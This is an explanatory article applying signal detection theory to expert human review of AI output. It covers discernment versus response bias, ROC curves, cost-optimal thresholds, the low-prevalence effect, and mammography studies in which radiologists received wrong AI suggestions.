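# Discernment and blanket skepticism in expert review of AI output: a signal-detection account

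## Four outcomes of a review, and how discernment and bias are measured

In expert review of AI output, a person with relevant training checks what an artificial intelligence (AI) system has produced before anyone acts on it. For example, a radiologist looks at a scan on which software has marked a suspicious spot, or a programmer reads code that a language model wrote and decides whether to keep it. Hospitals and companies rely on expert review because AI systems make mistakes. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also calls for human oversight of high-risk applications, as *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) notes.

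Reviewers can fail by accepting wrong outputs or by rejecting correct ones. A reviewer who catches nearly every error may be good at spotting errors or may simply reject most outputs, and the number of errors caught doesn't show which. Signal detection theory is a method for telling the two apart. It has roots in nineteenth-century work on how people perceive weights. It took its modern form in the early 1950s, when statistics and the psychology of perception converged on the same mathematics (Wixted, 2026, *Signal Detection Theory*).

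Signal detection theory uses two scores instead of one. Discernment, written d′ ("d prime"), is how well a reviewer separates correct from incorrect AI outputs, regardless of their general tendency to accept. The acceptance threshold, written c, is how much evidence the reviewer needs before accepting an output. It measures response bias, which is a general tendency to accept (c below zero) or reject (c above zero). A reviewer with little discernment and a high threshold rejects correct and incorrect outputs at almost the same rate, which is blanket skepticism. Blanket acceptance combines little discernment with a low threshold.

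### The two-by-two table

An AI output is either correct or incorrect, and the reviewer either accepts it or rejects it. That makes four outcomes.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output correct** | Hit | Miss (under-reliance) |
| **AI output incorrect** | False alarm (over-reliance) | Correct rejection |

The names come from experiments in which people listened for faint tones. Accepting a wrong output is called a "false alarm", odd as that sounds, because the signal the reviewer is looking for is correctness, and the reviewer has responded to a signal that was not there. The other two labels come from research on how people use AI advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The definition of appropriate reliance they favour requires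 that people can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. Little of this research concerns experts. They found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour and not just self-reported trust, and in 20 of them the participants were novices.

The four outcomes give only two independent rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer accepts, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of incorrect outputs that the reviewer accepts. The miss rate is 1 − H, and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F. Both H and F are necessary. If an examiner plants twenty errors in a batch and counts only how many the reviewer catches, the examiner has measured F but not H, and a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. Wixted describes the opposite case from memory research, in which the test measures only H. A participant who says "yes, I saw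 that one" to all 25 faces from an earlier list may have an excellent memory, or may have no memory of them and a habit of saying yes.

The table records what the reviewer did with the output, not whether the AI changed the reviewer's mind. A radiologist who would have called a scan clear anyway, and who accepts the software's wrong verdict of "clear", lands in the over-reliance cell even though the software didn't change the verdict. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore uses a stricter scheme that starts from the person's own first answer and counts over-reliance only when that answer was right, the AI was wrong, and the person switched. When the first answer and the advice already agree, nobody can infer reliance. Across ten datasets that Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed in *Beyond AI advice*, people and AI agreed about two-thirds of the time.

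Which scheme to use depends on what the investigator wants to know. The plain table is enough for studying whether errors get past the reviewer, since a missed error does its damage whatever the reason. Studying automation bias (following an automated suggestion where one's own reading of the evidence would have given a better answer) requires an unaided baseline, meaning the same reviewer's performance on the same cases without AI. Peters and Scharlau obtained this baseline by having participants sort a set of images alone, then sort the same images in a later session with advice from a mock-up AI that made scripted mistakes.

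### Two overlapping curves and a line between them

Signal detection theory assumes that evidence is noisy. A reviewer who examines an output forms an impression of how sound it is, which the theory treats as a number on a scale from "plainly wrong" to "plainly right". Correct outputs score higher on average, but individual scores vary. A correct diagnosis based on a blurry image may look doubtful, and a fabricated legal citation may look perfect. The reviewer's attention also varies, so the same output might score differently on another day.

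In the simplest version of the theory, the scores of correct and incorrect outputs form two bell curves of the same width, with the curve for correct outputs further to the right. The curves overlap, and the reviewer cannot tell which curve an output in the overlap came from. So the reviewer picks a point on the scale and accepts whatever scores above it. H is the share of the correct-output curve above that point, and F is the share of the incorrect-output curve above it. On this account, mistakes happen because some incorrect outputs look better than some correct ones, not because the reviewer lapses or guesses.

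Nobody can see the curves, but H and F are enough to work out how far apart they are and where the line falls. The tool is the z-score, which converts a proportion into a distance. On a bell curve with its peak at zero and a standard deviation of one, z(p) is the point that has a proportion p of the curve below it. Half the curve lies below the peak, so z(.50) = 0. About 84% lies below one standard deviation above the peak, so z(.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(.16) is about −1. Any spreadsheet computes it (in Excel the function is NORM.S.INV). The two measures are then

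d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

To see why these work, suppose the peak of the incorrect outputs is at 0, the peak of the correct ones is at d′, and the reviewer accepts anything above a point t. The share of incorrect outputs above t is F, so z(F) = −t. The share of correct outputs above t is H, so z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) cancels t and leaves d′, the distance between the peaks. Averaging the two and changing the sign gives t − d′/2, which is how far t is from the midpoint between the peaks.

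Wixted uses two imaginary people to show why this is useful. One accepts 84% of the true items and 16% of the false ones, while the other accepts 98% of the true items and 50% of the false ones. Both have a d′ of 2.0, so they distinguish true from false equally well, but the second person's threshold for accepting an item is a full standard deviation lower. On a test with equal numbers of true and false items, the first person would score 84% correct and the second 74%, and most people would wrongly conclude that the first has the better memory.

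### Three reviewers

The same arithmetic applies to people who review AI output. Consider three of them, all invented.

| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning reviewer | .90 | .20 | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| Blanket sceptic | .30 | .20 | 0.3 | +0.7 |
| Blanket accepter | .90 | .84 | 0.3 | −1.1 |

The sceptic and the discerning reviewer both catch 80% of the errors, but the sceptic discards 70% of the good outputs in the process, while the discerning reviewer discards 10%. A manager who audits only the errors they missed would rate them equal.

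Suppose each reviewer checks the same 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are correct. The sceptic rejects 710 of them, including 630 that are correct. Of the 290 outputs the sceptic passes, 20 (6.9%) are wrong, compared with 10% of the unreviewed batch. The discerning reviewer passes 830 outputs, of which 2.4% are wrong. The accepter passes 894, of which 9.4% are wrong, which is barely better than no review.

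Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of these three reviewers. On that batch the discerning reviewer makes the right decision 89% of the time, the accepter 83% and the sceptic 35%. The accepter looks almost competent because the AI was usually right and the accepter usually agreed with it. If half the outputs had been wrong, the accepter would have scored 53% and the sceptic 55%, with no change in how either of them reviews. The acceptance rate (the share of all outputs accepted), which Peters and Scharlau report alongside their signal detection analysis, has a similar weakness. It is 83% for the discerning reviewer and 89% for the accepter, a small gap between two reviewers who differ greatly in discernment.

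Encouraging the skeptic to trust the AI more lowers the threshold for accepting an output but leaves d′ unchanged. If the threshold falls until H reaches .90, F climbs to about .83, and the skeptic becomes the accepter. If the discerning reviewer instead became so strict as to accept only 30% of correct outputs, F would fall to less than half of one percent. This reviewer would reject most correct outputs but would not be showing blanket skepticism, since nearly everything they accepted would be right. Whether such strictness is worthwhile depends on how often the AI errs and how serious each kind of mistake is.

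Because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, it depends on the positions of both. The sceptic and the discerning reviewer in the table have the same F, which means that both set their threshold 0.84 standard deviations above the average wrong output. Their values of c differ because correct outputs stand out clearly to the discerning reviewer but barely to the sceptic. If the sceptic learned to recognise good outputs as well as the discerning reviewer does, and kept the same threshold relative to wrong outputs, c would fall from +0.7 to −0.2 without any change of attitude. A lower c therefore does not necessarily mean that a reviewer is more trusting, and it is useful to look at H and F as well.

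### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) graph plots each reviewer as a point, with F running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and H from 0 to 1 up the side. Someone who rejects everything is in the bottom left corner, and someone who accepts everything is in the top right. Reviewers who cannot tell correct output from incorrect output at all fall on the diagonal between those corners, because their H and F are equal. A perfect reviewer is in the top left corner, where H is 1 and F is 0.

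If the threshold is gradually relaxed while discernment stays fixed, the point moves from bottom left to top right along an arc that bows towards the top left corner. The arc bows more deeply the larger d′ is, so moving to a different arc requires a change in discernment. The discerning reviewer is on an arc that comes close to the corner. The sceptic and the accepter are far apart, but on practically the same shallow arc, which hardly leaves the diagonal.

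The area under the arc, a popular summary, equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct output looks sounder to the reviewer than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so a coin-flipper scores .50. The area is about .93 for the discerning reviewer and between .58 and .59 for the other two. This chance can also be measured directly by showing the reviewer one right and one wrong output together and asking which is right. Wixted points out that such a test involves no threshold, so ordinary percent correct is a fair measure. At work, though, reviewers usually see one output at a time and have to say yes or no to it.

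### "Is there a cancer?" and "Is the AI right?"

In medicine, the same mathematics can be applied to whether a patient's scan shows cancer or to whether the software's answer is correct, and it matters which question a study addresses. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, draw the same distinction with an imaginary forensic analyst, who must decide whether a suspect matches the evidence and also whether to trust a system that reports a match.

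The answers to the two questions are connected, but a reviewer can be biased on one and not on the other. A radiologist who calls every scan cancerous shows the most extreme bias possible on the question about the patient. Suppose the software calls half the scans cancerous and half clear, and is right equally often in both groups. The radiologist accepts every "cancer" verdict and rejects every "clear" one, right or wrong. H and F are both .50 and c is zero, so the same radiologist shows no bias and no discernment on the question about the AI.

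Benk and Miller's own experiment shows why one has to check what a study counts as a hit. They asked 290 people, some with AI help and some without, whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. They use the same formulas for d′ and c, but a hit in their study is spotting a theme that is present. People who received AI recommendations had a lower c than people who worked alone, which means they called themes present on weaker evidence. It does not show that they had become readier to accept whatever the AI suggested.

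Most radiology studies measure how well readers judge whether a patient has a disease. The detection rate is the share of diseased cases that a reader finds, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly leaves alone. In signal detection terms, these are the hit rate and one minus the false-alarm rate for the question "is there a cancer?". Medicine usually calls the detection rate "sensitivity", but signal detection theory uses that word for d′, and one can change without the other. A reader with a detection rate of .80 and a specificity of .90 has a d′ of about 2.1. If the reader becomes more willing to call cancer, so that the detection rate rises to .90 and specificity drops to .80, sensitivity in the medical sense has increased but d′ is unchanged. Recall, the machine learning term for the detection rate, can also rise without a change in d′. Some authors who write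 about AI oversight now specify which sensitivity they mean.

Radiologists also give graded answers. For mammograms, many of them use BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. Category 1 is a normal scan, 2 a benign finding, 3 probably benign (a chance of cancer of at most 2%), 4 suspicious and 5 highly suggestive of cancer. Category 0 means that the radiologist needs more images, and 6 marks a cancer that a biopsy has already proved. Since categories 1 to 5 run in order of suspicion, an investigator can set the cutoff between any two neighboring categories and get a separate pair of H and F each time. Together, these pairs trace out an ROC curve from a single set of readings.

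The usual way to collect such readings is a reader study, in which a group of clinicians interprets the same set of past cases. The investigators know the true diagnoses from biopsies or years of follow-up. To test an AI tool, each clinician typically reads the set once with it and once without, some weeks apart so that their memory of the cases fades. Investigators include a higher share of diseased cases than a clinic would see, because otherwise the set would contain too few cancers to analyze.

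### When the AI's error is the signal

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue for applying signal detection theory to human oversight of AI. Laws and ethical guidelines call for effective oversight, and Langer and colleagues argue that oversight can hardly be effective unless people reliably detect the system's errors. Because detecting errors is a signal detection task, the theory can help distinguish what makes people better at it from what only makes them more willing to report errors. Other researchers have also used the theory. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, for example, uses it to explain how people performed in two online experiments where they validated information that an AI had extracted.

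Langer and colleagues treat the AI's error as the signal and define response bias as the tendency to report an error. A hit is therefore a wrong output that the reviewer flags, and a false alarm is a correct output that the reviewer flags. In the notation above, their hit rate is 1 − F and their false-alarm rate is 1 − H. These rates give the same d′ as before but reverse the sign of c, so the discerning reviewer, at −0.2 in the table, would be at +0.2. Berger and colleagues build on this proposal in their model of advice-taking but count following correct advice as the hit, so a negative c means a tendency to accept, as it does under the definitions used here.

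Anyone who compares published values of c has to check which response each study counts as a hit. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which studies language models as overseers rather than people, counts rejecting an error as the hit, so a more negative c means a stronger tendency to reject. The paper illustrates this convention with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58%. Here, the false-alarm rate means that the overseer rejects 58% of the correct recommendations, not that it accepts errors. If accepting a correct recommendation is counted as the hit instead, H is .42 and F is .01, which would give a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of about +1.3. This overseer has the same discernment as the discerning reviewer in the table, but a far stricter criterion for accepting recommendations.

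Under either convention, filling in the table requires knowing which outputs were wrong, a requirement that Langer and colleagues bring out. A biopsy can settle this for a scan, but judging fairness requires first choosing a standard. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses their example of a hiring system that invites three of ten female candidates and four of ten male ones, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. If the standard requires at least 80%, this output is an error and a reviewer who flags it scores a hit, but if it requires only 70%, the same judgment counts as a false alarm.

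### Assumptions, small samples and extreme rates

The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, which may not hold for AI output. Correct answers to a question tend to resemble each other, whereas wrong answers range from the absurd to the nearly perfect, so the curve for wrong outputs may well be wider. Suppose it is 1.5 times as wide, with the peaks two units apart (in standard deviations of the correct outputs). A lenient reviewer who draws the line at the peak of the wrong outputs will have a computed d′ of 2.0. If the same reviewer draws the line one unit higher, d′ falls to 1.7, and at two units higher it falls to 1.3. If a lecture on the dangers of AI only raised this reviewer's threshold, an investigator who measured d′ before and after it would wrongly report that the reviewer had become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

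Wixted notes that measured ROC curves often depart from the equal-width pattern. In such cases the area under the curve is the safer measure because it does not depend on the exact shape of the distributions. Drawing the curve requires several points, which an investigator can get by asking reviewers for graded confidence or testing them under different instructions. A record of only acceptances and rejections gives one point, which is not enough to test the equal-width assumption.

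A more basic dispute is whether the evidence is graded at all. Rival theories hold that a person either detects something or guesses. Wixted argues against them, partly because people can report degrees of confidence. That seems right for looking at scans but is less obvious for some other kinds of review. A lawyer who looks up a citation either finds the case or does not, and may have little or no evidence about the citations they never look up. This kind of review is closer to the all-or-nothing account, and d′ is then a rough summary of how much the reviewer checked.

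A reviewer's d′ cannot be computed when H or F is exactly 0 or 1, because z is infinite at those values. A reviewer who catches every error, for example, has an F of 0. The standard correction assumes that the reviewer would have made a mistake given more trials. One version, which Wixted gives, replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/N and a rate of 1 with 1 − 0.5/N, where N is the number of correct outputs for H and of incorrect outputs for F. Someone who accepts all of 25 correct outputs then gets an H of .98. Another version, the log-linear correction that Chen and colleagues apply, adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before computing any rates.

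The choice of repair hardly matters with a decent number of trials, but with few trials the repair can largely determine the result. Two reviewers might both accept 90% of correct outputs and catch every error they meet. If one met three errors, the corrected F is .17 and d′ is about 2.2. If the other met twenty, the corrected F is .025 and d′ is about 3.2. This difference is as large as many effects that researchers hope to find, and it comes entirely from the number of errors in the test. The uncertainty is considerable even without extreme rates. For example, if a reviewer accepts two wrong outputs out of ten, the standard error of z(F) alone is about 0.45.

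This problem is worst when the AI is accurate. If a system is right 95% of the time, a reviewer would have to check about two hundred outputs to see ten errors. Investigators get around this by planting errors, but this makes the AI in the test less accurate than the one reviewers use at work. Benk and Miller gave each participant ten practice trials and ten test trials. That can be enough to compare averages across 290 people, using a statistical model that allows for individual differences, but it is too few to measure how discerning any one person is.

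Pooling everyone's answers into one table gets around small numbers but introduces another distortion. If a department has equal numbers of blanket sceptics and blanket accepters, and they all review the same outputs, its pooled H is .60 and its pooled F is .52. These rates give a d′ of 0.2 and a c of about −0.15. The department appears to have almost no bias, although every person in it has a strong one.

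## How much doubt is right, given error rates and costs

When a reviewer rejects a good output, somebody has to redo the work, or a healthy woman has to come back for tests she did not need. Without such costs, a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out. The best threshold for rejecting outputs can be calculated from the AI's error rate and the costs of rejecting a good output and accepting a bad one.

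### Deriving the best threshold

Suppose a reviewer's impression of an output is x, on a scale from "plainly wrong" to "plainly right". The expected cost of accepting the output is the probability that it is wrong, given x, times the cost of accepting a wrong output. The expected cost of rejecting it is the probability that it is right, given x, times the cost of rejecting a right output. Here the cost of an error is the extra loss compared with making the correct decision. The reviewer should accept whenever accepting has the lower expected cost.

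By Bayes' rule, the chance that an output is right given x depends on how common right outputs are and on how often right outputs make that impression. The same goes for wrong outputs. Collecting the impressions on one side and everything else on the other gives the rule: accept when

(how often right outputs look like this) / (how often wrong outputs look like this) > β

where

β = [P(wrong) × cost of accepting a wrong output] / [P(right) × cost of rejecting a right output]

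The fraction on the left of the rule is called the likelihood ratio. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives the same rule for warning systems, where the signal is a danger rather than a correct output.

To turn β into a threshold, measure x from the midpoint between the two bell curves, so that their peaks are at −d′/2 and +d′/2. The ratio of their heights at x is then e raised to the power d′x. The reviewer should draw the line where that ratio equals β, which is at

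c = ln β / d′

### An AI that is right 95% of the time

If an AI is right 95% of the time, and accepting a wrong output is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, then β is (.05 × 10) / (.95 × 1), or about 0.53. It is below one because right outputs are nineteen times as common as wrong ones, which outweighs the factor of ten. The best reviewer therefore accepts an output even when the evidence is nearly twice as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one.

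The table shows the best results that reviewers with different levels of discernment can achieve. The last column gives the total cost of their mistakes over 1,000 outputs, with the cost of rejecting one correct output set to 1.

| d′ | Best c | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.64 | 56% | 13% | 400 |
| 2 | −0.32 | 25% | 9% | 210 |
| 3 | −0.21 | 10% | 4% | 90 |

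With no review, the 50 wrong outputs would cost 500. The reviewer with a d′ of 1 reduces that cost only modestly and misses more than half of the errors, even at the best threshold. If a manager told this reviewer to catch 90% of errors, as the reviewer with a d′ of 3 does, the reviewer would have to reject 61% of the right outputs. That would bring the cost to about 630, which is worse than no review at all. Only discernment lets a reviewer catch rare errors without rejecting a lot of good work.

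A d′ near 1 is realistic. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. Those pooled rates (H = .90, F = .56) give a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of −0.7, and that c would be close to the best threshold in the example above. The experts caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four, so d′ depends on the size of the errors as well as on the reviewer.

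### When to doubt or trust across the board

Because the formula for c divides by d′, the best threshold moves further from zero as a reviewer's discernment falls. With a d′ of 0.3 and the same β of 0.53, the best c is about −2.1, and the reviewer should accept 99% of right outputs and 98% of wrong ones. At this β, accepting nearly everything is the best policy for a reviewer who can hardly tell right outputs from wrong ones, but it makes the review nearly pointless.

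Very costly errors justify more doubt. If accepting a wrong output costs a hundred times as much as rejecting a right one, β rises to 5.3. A reviewer with a d′ of 1 should then reject 88% of right outputs, at a total cost of about 910 per 1,000. Discarding everything unread would cost 950, so even with careful review, this reviewer hardly uses the AI. With a d′ of 3, the best threshold lets through 2% of the errors, rejects 17% of the right outputs and costs about 260.

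These calculations give rejection a fixed cost. But a reviewer who rejects the AI's answer often substitutes their own, so the cost depends on how accurate the reviewer is. On yes-or-no questions where both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the reviewer only has a choice to make when the two answers differ, and then exactly one of them is right. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the reviewer is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the AI alone is right on 19% of the questions and the reviewer alone on 4%. β is then 4/19, or 0.21, so the reviewer should lean heavily towards the AI. If the accuracies are reversed, β is 4.75 and general skepticism is correct. The model of advice-taking in Berger and colleagues likewise implies that people should lean towards the AI if it is more accurate than they are, lean against it if it is less accurate, and stay neutral if the two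 are about equally accurate.

People in their ten datasets did not behave this way. When a person's first answer differed from the AI's, the AI was right more often than the person (21% of all cases against 13%). People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, almost exactly the blanket skeptic's values. Given so little discernment, the best c would have been about −1.1. With that c, people would have settled about 21 of every 34 disagreements correctly, instead of 17 or 18. Following the AI every time would have done about as well. These are averages over very different tasks, some done by experts and many by laypeople, so the best c for any one task could differ a good deal.

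When an AI is much better than its reviewer, the reviewer can add little. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best d′ that a person and a yes-or-no aid could reach together when judging whether a danger is present. If both have a d′ of 1 and their evidence is independent, the pair can reach about 1.3. If the aid has a d′ of 2 and the person 1, the pair can reach only 2.06, and they do worse than the aid alone if the person gives it too little weight. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites an estimate that people may do worse with an aid than without one if the aid is right less than about 70–75% of the time.

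### What people do when targets are rare

People move their thresholds when base rates and costs change, but usually not far enough. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta", and Meyer and Kuchar cite examples from dental X-rays, factory inspection and military target detection. Similarly, people give too little weight to good automated aids and too much to worthless ones. *Transparent systems, opaque results* concludes that people depend more on an aid as it becomes more reliable, but that their dependence falls further below the level its reliability warrants.

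The best-studied case is the search for rare targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This increase in misses is called the low-prevalence effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too.

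*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Participants in these experiments judged whether a target was present, so a higher c means more reluctance to report one. Making targets rare raised c by a standardized effect of 1.8, which is very large, but had no reliable effect on d′. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true effect may be smaller, because the biggest shifts came from small studies and more than half of the eligible comparisons were excluded for lack of the necessary data.

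A shift of this kind can be correct. Someone with a d′ of 3 and a neutral threshold misses 7% of targets. If targets then become as rare as 1% and both kinds of error are equally harmful, the best threshold (c) is about 1.5, which gives a miss rate of 51%. By that standard, Wolfe's participants, who missed 30%, were still too eager to report targets. But a missed tumor or weapon does far more harm than a false alarm, which should lower the threshold. People respond less to such consequences than to rarity. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards helped people find rare targets, but prevalence had the stronger effect when the two conflicted.

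Having several people review the same item does not necessarily reduce errors. In one study in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the images contained one. If most annotators miss a target, combining their votes makes the error more certain.

The effect may also involve more than a threshold. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute the misses mainly to wandering attention. If they are right, telling people to report targets more readily would do little about the ones they never properly looked for.

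### A breast-screening list that was half cancer

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested what happens when cancer is common. They took mammograms from ordinary screening at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, 379 from women who were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years and 379 from women who stayed healthy. Cancer is rare in ordinary screening. For example, radiologists in a German program found about six cancers per 1,000 women (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

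Three breast radiologists reread the mammograms without knowing that half of the women had cancer. Two of them read each exam separately, and if either flagged anything, two of the three discussed whether to recall the woman. They read all the exams without AI, then again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked and scored suspicious spots. The d′ and c values below are calculated from the study's counts for the question "is there a cancer?".

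| | Detection rate | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 2.4 | +0.9 |
| Study readers without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Study readers with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 | +0.2 |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 2.2 | +0.6 |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study readers gradually noticed how common cancer was on the list and subconsciously became more willing to flag it. The fall in c fits this explanation, but d′ also fell, and a change of threshold alone should not have affected it. Unequal curve widths could explain some of the drop in d′, but to explain all of it, the cancer curve would have to be nearly three times as wide as the healthy one. A more likely cause is that the study readers had less information. The original radiologists, who were different people, could see each woman's biopsy history and reported symptoms. The study readers could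 see neither, and they had no earlier images. The comparison with the original screening therefore mixes the effect of prevalence with the effect of having less information.

The comparison with and without AI is cleaner, since the same radiologists read the same exams. The investigators set the AI's cutoff to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, so it flagged far fewer exams than the readers did. With AI, the readers also flagged fewer exams, changing 168 from positive to negative in their individual reads and only 6 the other way. Of the 168 changes, 111 were right and 57 dismissed a cancer. Nearly all were to exams that the reader had first rated in the middle of the five-point suspicion scale. After the joint discussions, the readers recalled 23 fewer women with cancer and 71 fewer healthy women than they had without AI.

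Whether that is an improvement depends on the base rate. On the study's list, the AI spared about three healthy women a recall for each additional missed cancer. At the same rates in ordinary screening, with six cancers per 1,000 women, it would spare about 500 for each additional missed cancer. Most people would probably object to the first trade, but many might accept the second.

### When the AI's mistakes are rare

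In the review of AI output, the rare event is the AI's mistake, whether or not the disease is also rare. The formula gives the same prediction for rare mistakes as for rare diseases. If the AI in the earlier example improves from 95% to 99% accuracy, β drops to 0.10, and the optimal reviewer with a d′ of 2 accepts 56% of wrong outputs instead of 25%. Fewer errors get through in total (about 6 per 1,000 outputs instead of 12), but the reviewer catches a smaller share of the errors. A falling catch rate therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer has become complacent.

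Close checking is also less worthwhile when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) considers a case in which a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. A full check then saves time overall only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. In the paper's experiment, an AI reviewer checked more as the stated error rate rose, though not in the way the theory predicted. It caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A reviewer who spends less time checking a reliable AI may therefore lose discernment as well as lower the threshold, unlike the typical participant in a search experiment.

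There are few direct tests on people. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment that varied an automated system's reliability. People detected more of the system's failures when it failed more often, as the low-prevalence effect would predict, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters judged job applicants' mathematical ability. According to that account, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. The recruiters' task is closer to expert review, but their worse decisions could have come from a lower threshold, less discernment or both.

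A recent experiment suggests that AI review may not work like a search for rare targets. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied systems that pass their difficult cases to a person. They had 226 people without special training sort 150 galaxy images each into two types, and varied how lopsided the mix was. A very lopsided mix made people less accurate on the common type, whereas the low-prevalence effect would have reduced accuracy on the rare type. The researchers suspect that people expected a more even mix and started to doubt correct answers when the same one kept coming up. The experiment varied the mix of images and not the AI's error rate, but a reviewer who expects an AI to make mistakes might similarly start rejecting good outputs after a long run of correct ones.

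Feedback may determine whether reviewers become more or less willing to flag errors as errors become rare. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity shifted thresholds more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. They also describe classification experiments without feedback in which people instead counted more things as targets as real ones became scarce. Many reviewers of AI output seldom find out whether the answers they accepted were wrong, so the large shifts in laboratory searches may overstate how readily they would start accepting rare errors.

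## Radiologists at different levels of experience given wrong suggestions

If experience makes radiologists more discerning, experienced radiologists should follow fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions than beginners do, but just as many of its correct ones. If experience only makes them warier, they should follow fewer of both. Several research groups have knowingly given radiologists wrong suggestions, and some of their results are detailed enough to distinguish these possibilities.

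### A simulated AI that was wrong about 12 mammograms in 40

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with the help of what looked like an AI system but was a simulation. It suggested a BI-RADS category for each mammogram, and the interface could also display a heatmap over the image. Eleven of the radiologists were inexperienced, 11 moderately experienced and 5 very experienced. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the publisher, RSNA.

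The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often each group chose the correct category.

| Radiologists | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

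All three groups did much worse when the suggestion was wrong, and each drop is very unlikely to be due to chance (the largest p-value was .003). The very experienced radiologists' performance dropped the least, but even they chose the wrong category more often than the right one.

Dratsch and colleagues did not publish values of d′ and c, but rough ones can be calculated from these percentages. The middle column is H, because a radiologist who chooses the correct category when the AI suggests it has accepted a right output. Choosing the correct category despite a wrong suggestion counts as rejecting a wrong output, so F is one minus the last column if every other rating under a wrong suggestion followed the AI.

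| Radiologists | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | .80 | .80 | 0.0 | −0.84 |
| Moderately experienced | .81 | .75 | 0.2 | −0.79 |
| Very experienced | .82 | .55 | 0.8 | −0.52 |

On these figures, the inexperienced radiologists are a clear case of blanket acceptance.

The very experienced radiologists did better in this experiment because they were more discerning, not because they were more skeptical. All three groups set their threshold between 0.8 and 0.9 standard deviations below the average right suggestion. The very experienced group has a higher c only because wrong suggestions looked worse to them.

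The advantage was small in practical terms. When the two columns are weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions, the inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for about 62% of the 40 mammograms, the moderately experienced for 64% and the very experienced for 71%. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%.

### Weak points of the conversion

The biggest assumption is that every wrong rating under a wrong suggestion followed the AI. A radiologist could also reject the AI's category and choose another wrong one, so the true F is probably lower than the table shows, and the true d′ higher. If only three-quarters of the wrong ratings matched the AI's suggestion, d′ would be about 0.6 for the inexperienced, 0.7 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. The difference between the inexperienced and the very experienced is more reliable than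 the d′ values. It would disappear only if all of the very experienced radiologists' wrong ratings matched the AI's suggestion, but just two-thirds or so of the inexperienced radiologists' did.

The experiment also didn't measure how accurately the radiologists rated mammograms without AI, so the fall from 80% to 20% among beginners combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If beginners would have rated half of the mammograms correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 points and right ones raised it by about 30. If they would have rated 70% correctly, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 50 points. Beginners presumably make more mistakes than veterans without AI, so part of the difference between the groups may come from mistakes they would have made anyway.

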